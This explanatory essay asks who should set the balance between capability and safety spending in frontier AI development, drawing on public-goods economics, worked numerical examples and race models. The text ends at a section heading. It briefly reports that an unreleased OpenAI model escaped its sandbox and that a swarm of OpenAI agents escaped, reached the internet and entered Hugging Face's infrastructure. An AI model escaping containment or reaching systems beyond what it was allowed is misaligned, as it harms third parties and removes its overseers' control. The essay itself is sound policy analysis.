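# Who should set the trade-off between capability and safety in frontier AI development

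## What is being decided, and by whom today

A company planning to train a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of the day, has to decide how much computing power ("compute"), staff and time to invest, and how much of that should go to safety rather than capability. Capability means whatever the model can do, including things nobody wants it to do, and safety means a lower chance that the model causes serious harm through misuse, theft or its own unintended behaviour. Customers pay for capability, while much of the benefit of safety goes to people who pay the company nothing and have no say in its plans. Policymakers, researchers and the companies themselves disagree over whether the balance should be set by each developer, the developers acting together, or a public authority.

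The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. It reports that costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and that, at that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Development starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a sequence of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and adds many of its safeguards. Staff then test the model, begin to use it inside the company and, if management agrees, release it to the public.

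### Four choices that set the trade-off

Management first decides how much to invest in a model, which strongly affects how capable it will be. It separately decides how to divide the money. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on one model, including $25 million on safety. Its safety share, the fraction of the training investment that goes to safety, is 5%. If the next model costs $1 billion, including $40 million for safety, the company can truthfully say it raised safety spending by 60%, even though the safety share fell to 4% and the new model can probably do more damage.

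The safety share is hard to measure because some work makes a model both safer and more useful, which economists call joint supply. A developer can also do more safety work without cutting capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so compute for safety can also come from the customers' portion. Staff time can be shifted in the same way. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and assigned the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

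The third choice is pace, meaning when a run starts and how quickly the developer moves from one stage or model to the next. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay had freed staff for security work and that they had since repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in the company's own systems. The decision about pace therefore also changed the safety share. A delay can help even if no staff are reassigned, because some safety research needs time more than compute. But a developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

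The remaining decision is who may use the finished model, and under what conditions. Internal use matters because a developer can use a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before doing this with a new frontier model; Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. For public release, a developer can withhold the model, offer it to a small group first, sell access through an online service it controls, or publish it for anyone to copy.

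Rules that cover only the release of models would miss part of the danger. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. OpenAI said it did so because developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

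### What safety covers, and who gains from it

Economists call a decision's effects on people outside it external benefits or external costs. A beekeeper whose bees pollinate the neighbour's apple trees provides an external benefit, because the neighbour gets more apples without paying for the bees. A household that heats with a smoky stove imposes an external cost on the people next door, who breathe the smoke but had no say in the choice. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be excluded from. A street lamp is a public good, for example, because one pedestrian does not use up the light and nobody can practically charge each passer-by for it.

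An owner who considers only private gain will tend to provide too little of what helps outsiders and too much of what harms them. Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The argument is weaker for kinds of safety where the developer keeps more of the benefit.

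Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users and closing the accounts of criminals. Most of the people these measures protect are outsiders. For example, the victim of a fake intimate image made with a model may never have dealt with the developer. The developer benefits too, chiefly through a better reputation and less exposure to lawsuits. But safeguards that also block legitimate work will annoy paying customers, so a stricter filter can leave the developer worse off.

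Securing a model's weights is closer to ordinary self-interest for a developer. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A theft could give a rival the result of an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer has good reason to prevent one. Outsiders also benefit from this security, because a thief need not keep the model's safeguards in place. But the developer has a commercial reason to spend on security only up to the value of what it would lose, and a stolen model might do far more harm than that to everyone else.

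Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. Developers have a commercial reason to prevent everyday failures, because a business will not keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files. Rarer failures can harm third parties. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that runs a widely used platform for AI software.

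If a developer pays for a new way to detect dangerous behaviour and publishes it, its competitors can use it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes small improvements to established safety techniques from more exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and results that others can use. It suggests that companies therefore probably do too little exploratory research, and it describes what a joint research venture on safety would provide as "essentially a public good".

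### The candidate deciders

One argument for leaving the decision to each developer is that its staff know what data went into the model, what went wrong during development and how the internal tests turned out, and much of this is never shared outside the company. They can also act within days. But they lack a strong reason to count outsiders' losses in full, and doing so may put them at a competitive disadvantage.

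Developers could instead decide jointly. If one limit on speed or risk bound every frontier developer, none would lose ground to another by being careful. In an open letter quoted at length in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote that acting alone is difficult because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure to keep going. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace, rather than asking the companies to make a pact.

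A pact between the leaders would also tend to keep them in the lead. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects an industry-wide freeze to leave the market to whoever has the strongest model when it starts. A pact also faces a legal obstacle. Four consumers have sued several leading developers, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would hold back the subscriptions consumers pay for, as New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported.

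Customers and courts can influence the trade-off by changing which choices are profitable for developers. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model bears some of the cost when the model misbehaves, so it may pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) works from this mechanism. Market pressure reflects the concerns of buyers, but courts can also protect other people, since a stranger who is harmed can sue, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the harm. It is uncertain whether this works for AI, because victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application and the user. Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careless developers higher premiums.

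A public authority, such as a legislature, a regulator or an international body, can compel a company that would never have signed a pact. In principle, it could make any of the four choices. One proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers, and a monthly ceiling on risk. Some of the people who now make these choices want an authority to take on part of the job. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing for several severe risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needs to catch up. But officials know less about the models than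 developers do, and major legislation usually takes years, while the best models improve from month to month.

Different parties can make the four choices. A regulator could set the conditions for release and leave scale to the company, or set an acceptable level of risk and let each developer find the cheapest way to meet it.

As of early December 2026, company management still makes most of these choices, including how far to scale, what share of resources goes to safety and how fast to move. Existing laws affect these decisions mainly in minor ways. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Many developers have a safety framework, their own published rules on which dangers trigger which safeguards,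 but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these documents sometimes lack independent audits and a clear statement of who has the final say. Public release in the United States is a partial exception. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes government approval before release as in effect the Trump administration's current approach, although the bills that would write a power to block models into law are still pending.

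### Three questions that people run together

Who decides today is a question of fact, and the answer can differ for each of the four choices. Who would decide best is a question about consequences, and the answer depends on who has the information, who has incentives to choose well, and who can enforce a decision. Who has the right to decide is a question about legitimacy. These questions can have different answers. In medicine, for example, a doctor may be better able than the patient to judge a treatment, but the patient may still refuse it.

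In much of the public argument, people switch between these questions without saying so. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* opposes both nationalising the frontier companies and licensing their models, and prefers to have private organisations verify safety claims. It argues that the risks are too varied for one licensing body to handle and that industry or anti-AI groups would put political pressure on it. These are mainly reasons to expect a licensing body to make bad decisions. Someone could accept all of them and still deny that a company is entitled to expose strangers to a danger they never agreed to.

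In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos objects to companies alone assessing the risks and deciding how much of it society should accept. The first objection concerns competence, since a firm that profits from a product may judge its dangers badly. The second would hold even if the firm's estimate were perfect, because knowing the chance of a disaster does not determine who has the right to accept that risk.

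Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes letting a citizens' assembly set the pace. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier companies and national governments. For anyone who thinks the people at risk should decide, its legitimacy makes it a strong candidate. But a legitimate assembly might still be unable to follow the technical evidence, keep up with developers or get its decisions carried out.

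## How one investment yields private and public benefits

How well a developer would set the trade-off depends on how closely its own gains follow everyone else's. Two areas of economic theory are relevant, one on public goods and the other on joint supply, in which a single outlay yields two or more goods.

### From cattle to fire stations

Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives beef and hides, and wheat and straw, as examples of goods that producers cannot easily make separately. After repealing the Corn Laws, England began importing much of its wheat without the straw, and straw became scarce and expensive there.

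In Marshall's simplest case, every bullock yields meat and leather in fixed quantities. Suppose that raising a bullock costs £20 and its hide sells for £5. The carcass must then sell for at least £15, or farmers will raise fewer cattle. If shoemakers bid the price of hides up to £8, farmers will raise more cattle, and more meat will reach the market even though demand for meat has not risen. Higher demand for one product thus increases the supply of the other. But nobody can work out the cost of the meat alone, because the farmer spent the £20 on the whole animal.

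Marshall thought that strictly fixed proportions were rare. After foreign wool began to reach England, for example, English breeders selected sheep that put on a lot of good meat early, and accepted somewhat worse wool. When producers can alter the proportions, each product has its own cost, which is the money they would save by making slightly less of it and the same amount of everything else. By this definition, the cost of safety is what a developer would save by making a model slightly less safe and no less capable. If safety and capability came in fixed proportions, this saving would be impossible, and the cost of safety alone would have no meaning.

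In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of *The Demand and Supply of Public Goods* (1968), the economist James Buchanan extended Marshall's reasoning to goods that many people share. One of his examples is a fire station nearer to one resident than another. They share the station, but an extra set of hoses might add three times as much protection for the nearer resident. Buchanan therefore treated each person's protection as a separate product, like the meat and the hide, and the station as the unit of joint supply, which yields all these products at once.

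If the town has only one possible site for its fire station, each resident's share of the protection is fixed, and the town has to decide only how much protection to buy. If it can choose among sites, it also has to decide whom to favour. It faces the same choice when it trains its police. Officers who train mainly to break up riots give more protection to shopkeepers with plate-glass windows, and officers who train to catch safecrackers give more to people who keep cash in a safe.

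### One condition for quantity and another for mix

Paul Samuelson published the standard condition for the quantity of a public good in 1954. If n people share the good, the best quantity is the one at which

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where each MB (marginal benefit) is what one person would pay for one more unit, and MC (marginal cost) is what that unit costs to produce. Suppose that three households would pay $40, $30 and $50 for another street lamp, and that the lamp costs $100. Together they would pay $120, so the lamp is worth installing, although none of them would buy it alone. Bread works differently because a loaf that one person eats feeds nobody else. Each buyer's own benefit from another loaf has to cover the cost.

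If the budget stays the same, moving the fire station one street closer to the first resident protects her better and her neighbour worse. The town should keep moving it until the value of her extra protection just equals the value of the protection he loses. Similarly, an AI developer has the right mix of capability and safety when the last dollar moved from capability to safety adds as much value through safety as it removes through capability, counting everyone affected. Buchanan observed that theorists had studied quantity almost exclusively for about 25 years and had neglected the mix.

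Buchanan's example of a child's education is closer to the AI case than the fire station is. The child's family gains most, but the neighbours gain too, because an educated child is less likely to commit crimes or take part in corrupt politics later. He suggested, with many qualifications, that vocational training might do more for the family and general education more for the neighbours. A family that pays the whole bill would therefore tend to buy too little education, and too vocational a kind. If the neighbours help to pay, they can influence both the amount and the kind of schooling, and private schools can still do the teaching.

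Economists call something like this an impure public good because it gives its buyer a private benefit and other people a shared one. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed the standard model, in which each unit a person buys yields fixed amounts of a private benefit and a public one. The public part adds to a total that everybody shares. When other people buy more, a buyer may cut back and rely on them, as with any public good. But the private benefit gives her a reason to keep buying, and she may even buy more if that benefit is worth more to her when the shared total is larger. In *Shared Consumption*, Weymark (2003) built a more general model from Buchanan's proposal, with purely private and purely public goods as special cases.

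AI safety fits this description, and the private benefit explains why developers invest in some safety even when no law requires it. Whether they invest enough depends on the size of the shared benefit relative to the private one, and on how capability affects outsiders.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer spends c on capability and s on safety, both in units of $100 million, and chooses them to make this sum as large as possible:

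A√c + B√s − c − s.

A is the strength of the developer's gain from capability, and B is the strength of its gain from safety. The square roots give diminishing returns, so four times the spending brings only twice the gain. The developer increases each kind of spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. It therefore spends c = A²/4 on capability and s = B²/4 on safety, which makes safety's share of the total B²/(A² + B²).

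If A is 4 and B is 1 for the developer alone, it spends $400 million on capability and $25 million on safety, a safety share of 5.9%. The same formulas give the best choice for everyone when A and B also include the outsiders' gains and losses.

| Whose gains count | A | B | Capability (c) | Safety (s) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's only | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 5.9% |
| Outsiders gain from safety | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.25 | 36% |
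| Outsiders gain from safety and from capability | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Outsiders gain from safety and lose from capability | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |
| Outsiders' gains double both values | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 5.9% |

If outsiders gain only from safety, spending on capability should stay at $400 million while spending on safety rises from $25 million to $225 million. This meets Samuelson's condition, because the last dollar spent on safety is worth about 33 cents to the developer and 67 cents to outsiders, which add up to the dollar spent. Compared with the developer's preferred plan, the developer is $100 million worse off and outsiders are $200 million better off. Outsiders could therefore compensate the developer in full and still come out ahead, if they could organise themselves to pay.

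In all three cases with B at 3, the best amount of safety spending is $225 million. The safety share varies between 20% and 50% only because the best amount of capability spending varies between $900 million and $225 million. Two people could therefore agree on how much to spend on safety but disagree about the right percentage, because they disagree about how capability affects outsiders. One might expect more capable models to lead to cheap medical research, and the other might expect more damaging cyberattacks.

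A developer can choose the right safety share and still get the total investment badly wrong. If outsiders' gains double both A and B, the best share is still 5.9%, but the total investment should be four times as large. A rule requiring a higher safety share would not fix the underinvestment. In general, a developer left alone chooses the right mix only when outsiders' interests change A and B in the same proportion.

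Now suppose that the mix cannot change, and every model comes with safety spending equal to one sixteenth of its capability spending. Those are the proportions that the developer chose for itself. The sum to maximise becomes

(A + B/4)√c − (17/16)c,

and the best total investment is proportional to (A + B/4)². For the developer alone, A + B/4 is 4.25. If outsiders gain from safety, so that B is 3, it is 4.75, and the best investment is about 25% larger than the one the developer would choose. More of the whole package is then the only way to get more safety. If outsiders also lose from capability, so that A falls to 3, the figure is 3.75 and the investment should be about 22% smaller.

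The remedy therefore depends on whether the mix can change. With A at 4 and B at 3, subsidising the whole package at a fixed mix would yield a net gain of about $6 million, whereas correcting the mix would yield $100 million. If the mix can change, an authority that paid for larger training runs in the hope of getting safety as a by-product would miss almost all of the available benefit. Only measurements on real systems can show how much the mix can change.

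### What the example leaves out

The formula treats capability and safety as separate purchases, but one piece of work can advance both. It also assumes that the developer knows what each dollar will achieve, although some safety research fails and some dangers are unforeseen. It includes only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility that rivals will take a developer's customers while that developer runs more tests. Finally, it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so the plan with the best total could still leave some outsiders much worse off if nobody compensates them.

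The formula's most serious omission is that a catastrophe would also destroy the value of capability. Under the formula, a developer can skip safety work entirely and still collect the full gain from its model. A more realistic version would multiply the gains by the probability that no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a model is worth $800 million to its developer, outsiders have $20 billion at stake, and a catastrophe would wipe out both. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth $8 million to the developer and $200 million to outsiders. The developer has its own reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it receives less than 4% of the total benefit.

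This change also makes the value of each kind of spending depend on the other. In the original formula, the best amount of safety spending is the same for a small model as for a large one. If a catastrophe can destroy everything, safety is worth more when there is more to lose, and capability is worth less when the danger is high. If greater capability also raises the probability of a catastrophe, a developer that doubles the scale of its training may need to more than double its spending on safety.

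### When private demand already supplies enough

An external benefit does not prove that a developer spends too little. *Externality* (Buchanan and Stubblebine, 2006; first published in 1962) distinguishes external effects that leave room for mutual gain from those that do not. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, recommends reading it alongside the better-known work of Arthur Pigou and Ronald Coase because it helps identify the external effects that matter for policy.

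An external benefit may be large in total but zero at the margin, meaning that outsiders would gain nothing from further investment. Suppose customers insist on a coding assistant that almost never corrupts a file. People who depend on the customers' software also benefit, perhaps greatly. But if customers already demand more reliability than those people need, a subsidy for more reliability would bring no further benefit to anyone outside the sale.

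In other cases, an extra unit of safety would benefit outsiders, but by less than it costs. If another month of tests would cost the developer $10 million more than the tests are worth to it, and would be worth $6 million to everyone else, no payment could leave both sides better off. Safety is under-provided when the next unit would be worth more to everyone, including the developer, than it costs. Showing that outsiders benefit greatly from safety is therefore not enough to show that they should have more of it. The case that safety is already adequately supplied is probably strongest for everyday reliability. It is much weaker for preventing rare disasters, where the next unit of safety could still be worth a great deal to outsiders.

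Competition can also supply a jointly produced good in the right amount if sellers can exclude people who do not pay. A butcher and a tanner pay different prices for parts of the same bullock, and competition among farmers drives the total towards the cost of the animal. Samuelson's condition likewise equates a sum of benefits with a single cost. *Joint Supply, the Taussig-Pigou Controversy, and the Competitive Provision of Public Goods* (Ekelund and Hulett, 1973) connected this idea with an older dispute about why railways charged different rates for different freight. Frank Taussig attributed the differences to joint costs, while Pigou attributed them to monopoly power.

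A developer can charge a bank more for a better-tested model and refuse to supply a bank that will not pay. It cannot make the same offer to a stranger whom a criminal might attack with the model, because making the model safe for one stranger makes it safe for all of them. Competition can therefore reward developers for the safety that customers want for themselves, but outsiders mostly do not offer developers money for the safety they want.

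In theory, competition can even produce too much of a shared good. Buchanan described a model by Earl Thompson in which this happens when rival sellers offer the good unit by unit. Buchanan thought the model had limited relevance in general but might apply to research and education. Safety research that developers could sell to each other might be an example, but findings that anyone can copy once they appear would not be.

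Comparing totals can also mislead because private choice can lead to the right amount of spending but the wrong method of production. In *The Efficient Production of External Economies*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1970) examined a case that Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis had used to question whether external benefits lead to under-provision. Two people buy vaccinations against a contagious disease. The first person's shots protect only him, while the second person's shots protect both of them. Left to themselves, they buy the same total number of shots as an ideal joint plan would provide. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that the joint plan produces more immunity from the same number of shots because it gives more of them to the second person.

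Suppose two AI companies each spend $50 million on safety. One develops a detector for dangerous behaviour that works on any company's model, and the other improves a filter that works only on its own. If outsiders would gain more from a better detector than from a better filter, moving $20 million from the filter to the detector would make them safer without increasing total spending. We therefore can't tell from the industry's safety budget alone whether it is buying enough safety.

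Olson and Zeckhauser added that the potential victims can sometimes reduce a harm more cheaply than its source can. A hospital might repair a weakness in its software for less than a developer would lose by removing a useful skill from its model. So the best division of safety work may include people who don't train models. But if the hospital could count on full compensation for any attack, it would have less reason to make the repair.

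### Safety as a global public good

The outsiders in these examples could live anywhere. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider whether safety is like a stable climate, which benefits people in every country regardless of who paid for it. They argue that companies and governments may wait for others to pay, leaving total spending on safety below what would be best for everyone.

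Their analysis separates the shared benefit, lower risk from AI, from the resources used to produce it. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and a researcher who works for one laboratory is not available to another. A patent or trade secret can keep a safety tool from other developers for a while. The resulting protection is harder to confine, because a model that does not help start an epidemic protects people in other countries too.

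Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish three ways separate efforts can combine. For some problems, everyone's contributions add up, as when many countries develop common standards for assessing models. For others, the outcome depends on the weakest link, since one careless developer could endanger everyone. For still others, a single success is enough, such as a new method for proving that a system behaves correctly, which everyone could then use.

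Who should decide may differ between these problems. A single developer or government could pay for a breakthrough and give it away without anyone else's agreement. But where the weakest link determines the outcome, extra spending by the most careful developer may achieve very little, and someone must be able to influence the least careful one. A general call for more safety spending does not distinguish between these situations.

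The authors' main caveat is that safety and capability are often hard to separate, a problem they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for examining a model's internal workings could help its overseers find dangerous behaviour and also help engineers build a more powerful model. A government that shared such a tool with a rival state might therefore make the rival's AI safer but also strengthen the rival. The authors also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work.

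They regard some safety work as clearly separable from capability, including tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down. The work they consider entangled with capability includes alignment research, reliability improvements, and methods for supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check.

Entangled work supplies safety and capability jointly, as a bullock supplies both meat and hide. Because the capability will sell, a developer already has a commercial reason to pay for the work, so the case for public money is weaker than the word "safety" suggests. Publishing the results may also do more harm than publishing separable work, such as a shutdown procedure. Separable work brings the developer little extra revenue, so the developer is more likely to neglect it, but other people can adopt it without gaining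 much dangerous capability. The argument from public goods is therefore most persuasive for separable work.

Describing safety as everybody's concern also has political drawbacks, according to Blomquist and colleagues. It may weaken the pressure on the few companies and governments that control frontier development. Companies may invest less in safety advances that they expect to have to share. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their own development, as some feared emissions limits would during climate negotiations.

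### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate the right amount of spending, starting from the value that US government agencies place on preventing a death, commonly about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

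Unlike the worked example, his model includes a catastrophe that ends all future value. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the end of a period, which lasts ten years in his main case, humanity either dies out or survives to enjoy the future. People should spend on prevention until one more dollar of it is worth as much as one more dollar of consumption. If x is the fraction of income spent on prevention, this happens when

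x/(1 − x) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately cautious numbers. He assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the effectiveness (0.01), the risk (0.01) and the value of life (180) gives 0.018, so prevention should receive about 1.8% of GDP.

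The full calculation assumes that spending becomes less effective as it rises. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by Jones's formula would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%. The spending is still worthwhile in the model because the lives at stake are worth so much. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year.

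Jones also varied his assumptions at random, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the effectiveness of spending anywhere from useless to almost perfect. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations. In about a third of them, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending could do little about it. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in most cases, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year. He told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

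Counting future generations, which these results ignore, would raise the figures. The risk that Jones assumes is also lower than many researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on the question. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed effectiveness of spending. Governments have long assigned a value to a life, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars would remove. Jones's range for that number reflects this ignorance, so the average of 8% depends on the range he chose and is not a budget recommendation.

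The model also gives little guidance on who should pay. It treats the population as one representative person and assumes that everybody else automatically spends the same amount. Real people could each hope that others would pay, so a sum that is in everyone's interest might never be raised voluntarily. The percentage is a fraction of national income, not the share of their own budgets that developers should spend on safety, and the model does not specify whether a company, a university or a government would do the work. Jones suggests, among other options, taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

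Finally, Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so nobody in the model can reduce the danger by building less capable systems. He considered that choice in earlier work and found that people might accept quite large risks if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. A person with cancer, for example, could rationally accept some danger from a technology that might produce a cure. As in the worked example, capability can benefit outsiders, though here the benefit is measured in lives instead of dollars. A large safety budget therefore need not imply a small capability budget.

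### Why a public good need not have a public supplier

In *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan argued that a good's physical characteristics cannot by themselves show who should supply it, because every arrangement has defects. On this view, the fact that safety is a public good does not establish that a public authority should decide how much of it to buy. Settling that question requires comparing what private and collective arrangements would actually deliver.

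Any arrangement has to settle how much to produce, how to cover the cost and how to distribute the benefits. Charging for a purely public good is wasteful because it excludes people who could have enjoyed it at no extra cost. Providing it free avoids that waste but requires taxes, which distort other choices, and a political rule for setting the amount. Since everyone has to accept the same amount, some people will get more than they wanted and others less. Even for a purely public good, Buchanan presumed neither approach to be better and thought they had to be compared case by case.

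Olson and Zeckhauser believed that external benefits gave a stronger case for collective action than Buchanan had allowed. But they conceded in a footnote that collective provision may work so badly in practice that the distorted market is often the lesser evil. Similarly, an AI developer that ignores most of the benefit to strangers could still choose better than an authority that badly misjudges which safety work is effective. The developer could also choose much worse, and classifying safety work as a public good does not establish which is more likely.

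Buchanan also separated paying for a good from producing it. A town can finance fire protection and hire a private company to run the engines. Similarly, a government could pay developers or universities to do safety research without training a model itself.

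## Models of developers who race one another

The worked example had only one developer, but race models have several. Economists use these models to work out how fast each developer would go, given what it expects the others to do, and to compare that with the pace that would be best for the developers as a group. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

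*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of a race between developers. Each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first weakens its reasons to be careful. Suppose two developers each need 24 months to build a powerful system, including six months of safety tests. Either could win by dropping the tests if the other kept them. If both drop them, neither gains a lead, and the winning system is untested. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the 2016 model is static, so it leaves out how developers watch and respond to one another.

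### More developers, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. Only one firm wins the race, but a catastrophe hurts all of them, whichever firm causes it.

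The industry has a fixed pool of resources, however many firms share it. When more firms share the pool, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. This is probably because a firm's safety work matters most if that firm wins, and each new rival makes that less likely.

Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost a developer $100 billion whether or not it had joined the race, and winning safely would bring it $60 billion. If it stays out, its rival will build AGI with a 50% chance of catastrophe, so the developer expects to lose $50 billion. If it joins, it has an even chance of winning, but the extra haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 60%. It then expects to lose $60 billion from catastrophe and gain $12 billion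 from winning, a net loss of $48 billion. Joining is slightly better, although the developer would much prefer that nobody built AGI. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can pursue both speed and safety. Rationing compute in a concentrated industry could therefore increase the danger. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, which is roughly the opposite of ordinary competition policy.

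Bueno de Mesquita also argues that developers may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a limit on everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a request is therefore weak evidence that a developer cares about outsiders, but the rules could still be worth adopting.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a quantitative model of a race among three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers.

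A larger research share shortens the period, but less than proportionally. If a developer halves its share from 50% to 25%, the period lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, because the developer's compute keeps doubling every six months and it has more compute by the later stages.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. It rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each stage, but it also makes each stage last longer. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

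A catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all three. Each developer therefore tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (B + Π × chance of winning),

where B is what every surviving developer gets and Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership. Arriving first helps but does not guarantee the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

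Now suppose a developer considers taking one month longer. Gan calls the resulting fall in cumulative hazard the value of a month, V. If all the developers slow down together, someone still wins the prize, so the only cost to the group is waiting longer for the payoff. They should accept the delay if

V ≥ r,

where r is the monthly discount rate. A developer acting alone also loses some of its chance of winning. And it counts only the danger to its own stake, although its slower pace would protect its rivals' stakes too. With N developers, it accepts the delay only if

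V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers, a common rule accepts any delay that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25% a month. A racing developer requires 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring rivals' losses, and about 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

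| Who sets the pace, and how | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 69-month rule comes close to a ban on capability research. Developers still reach the end of the period because, at Gan's growth rate, their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. It is unclear who would pay for those chips while models improved so slowly. The rule with a deadline is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Even that rule requires a delay about nine times as long as the six weeks Anthropic announced.

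### What Gan assumed

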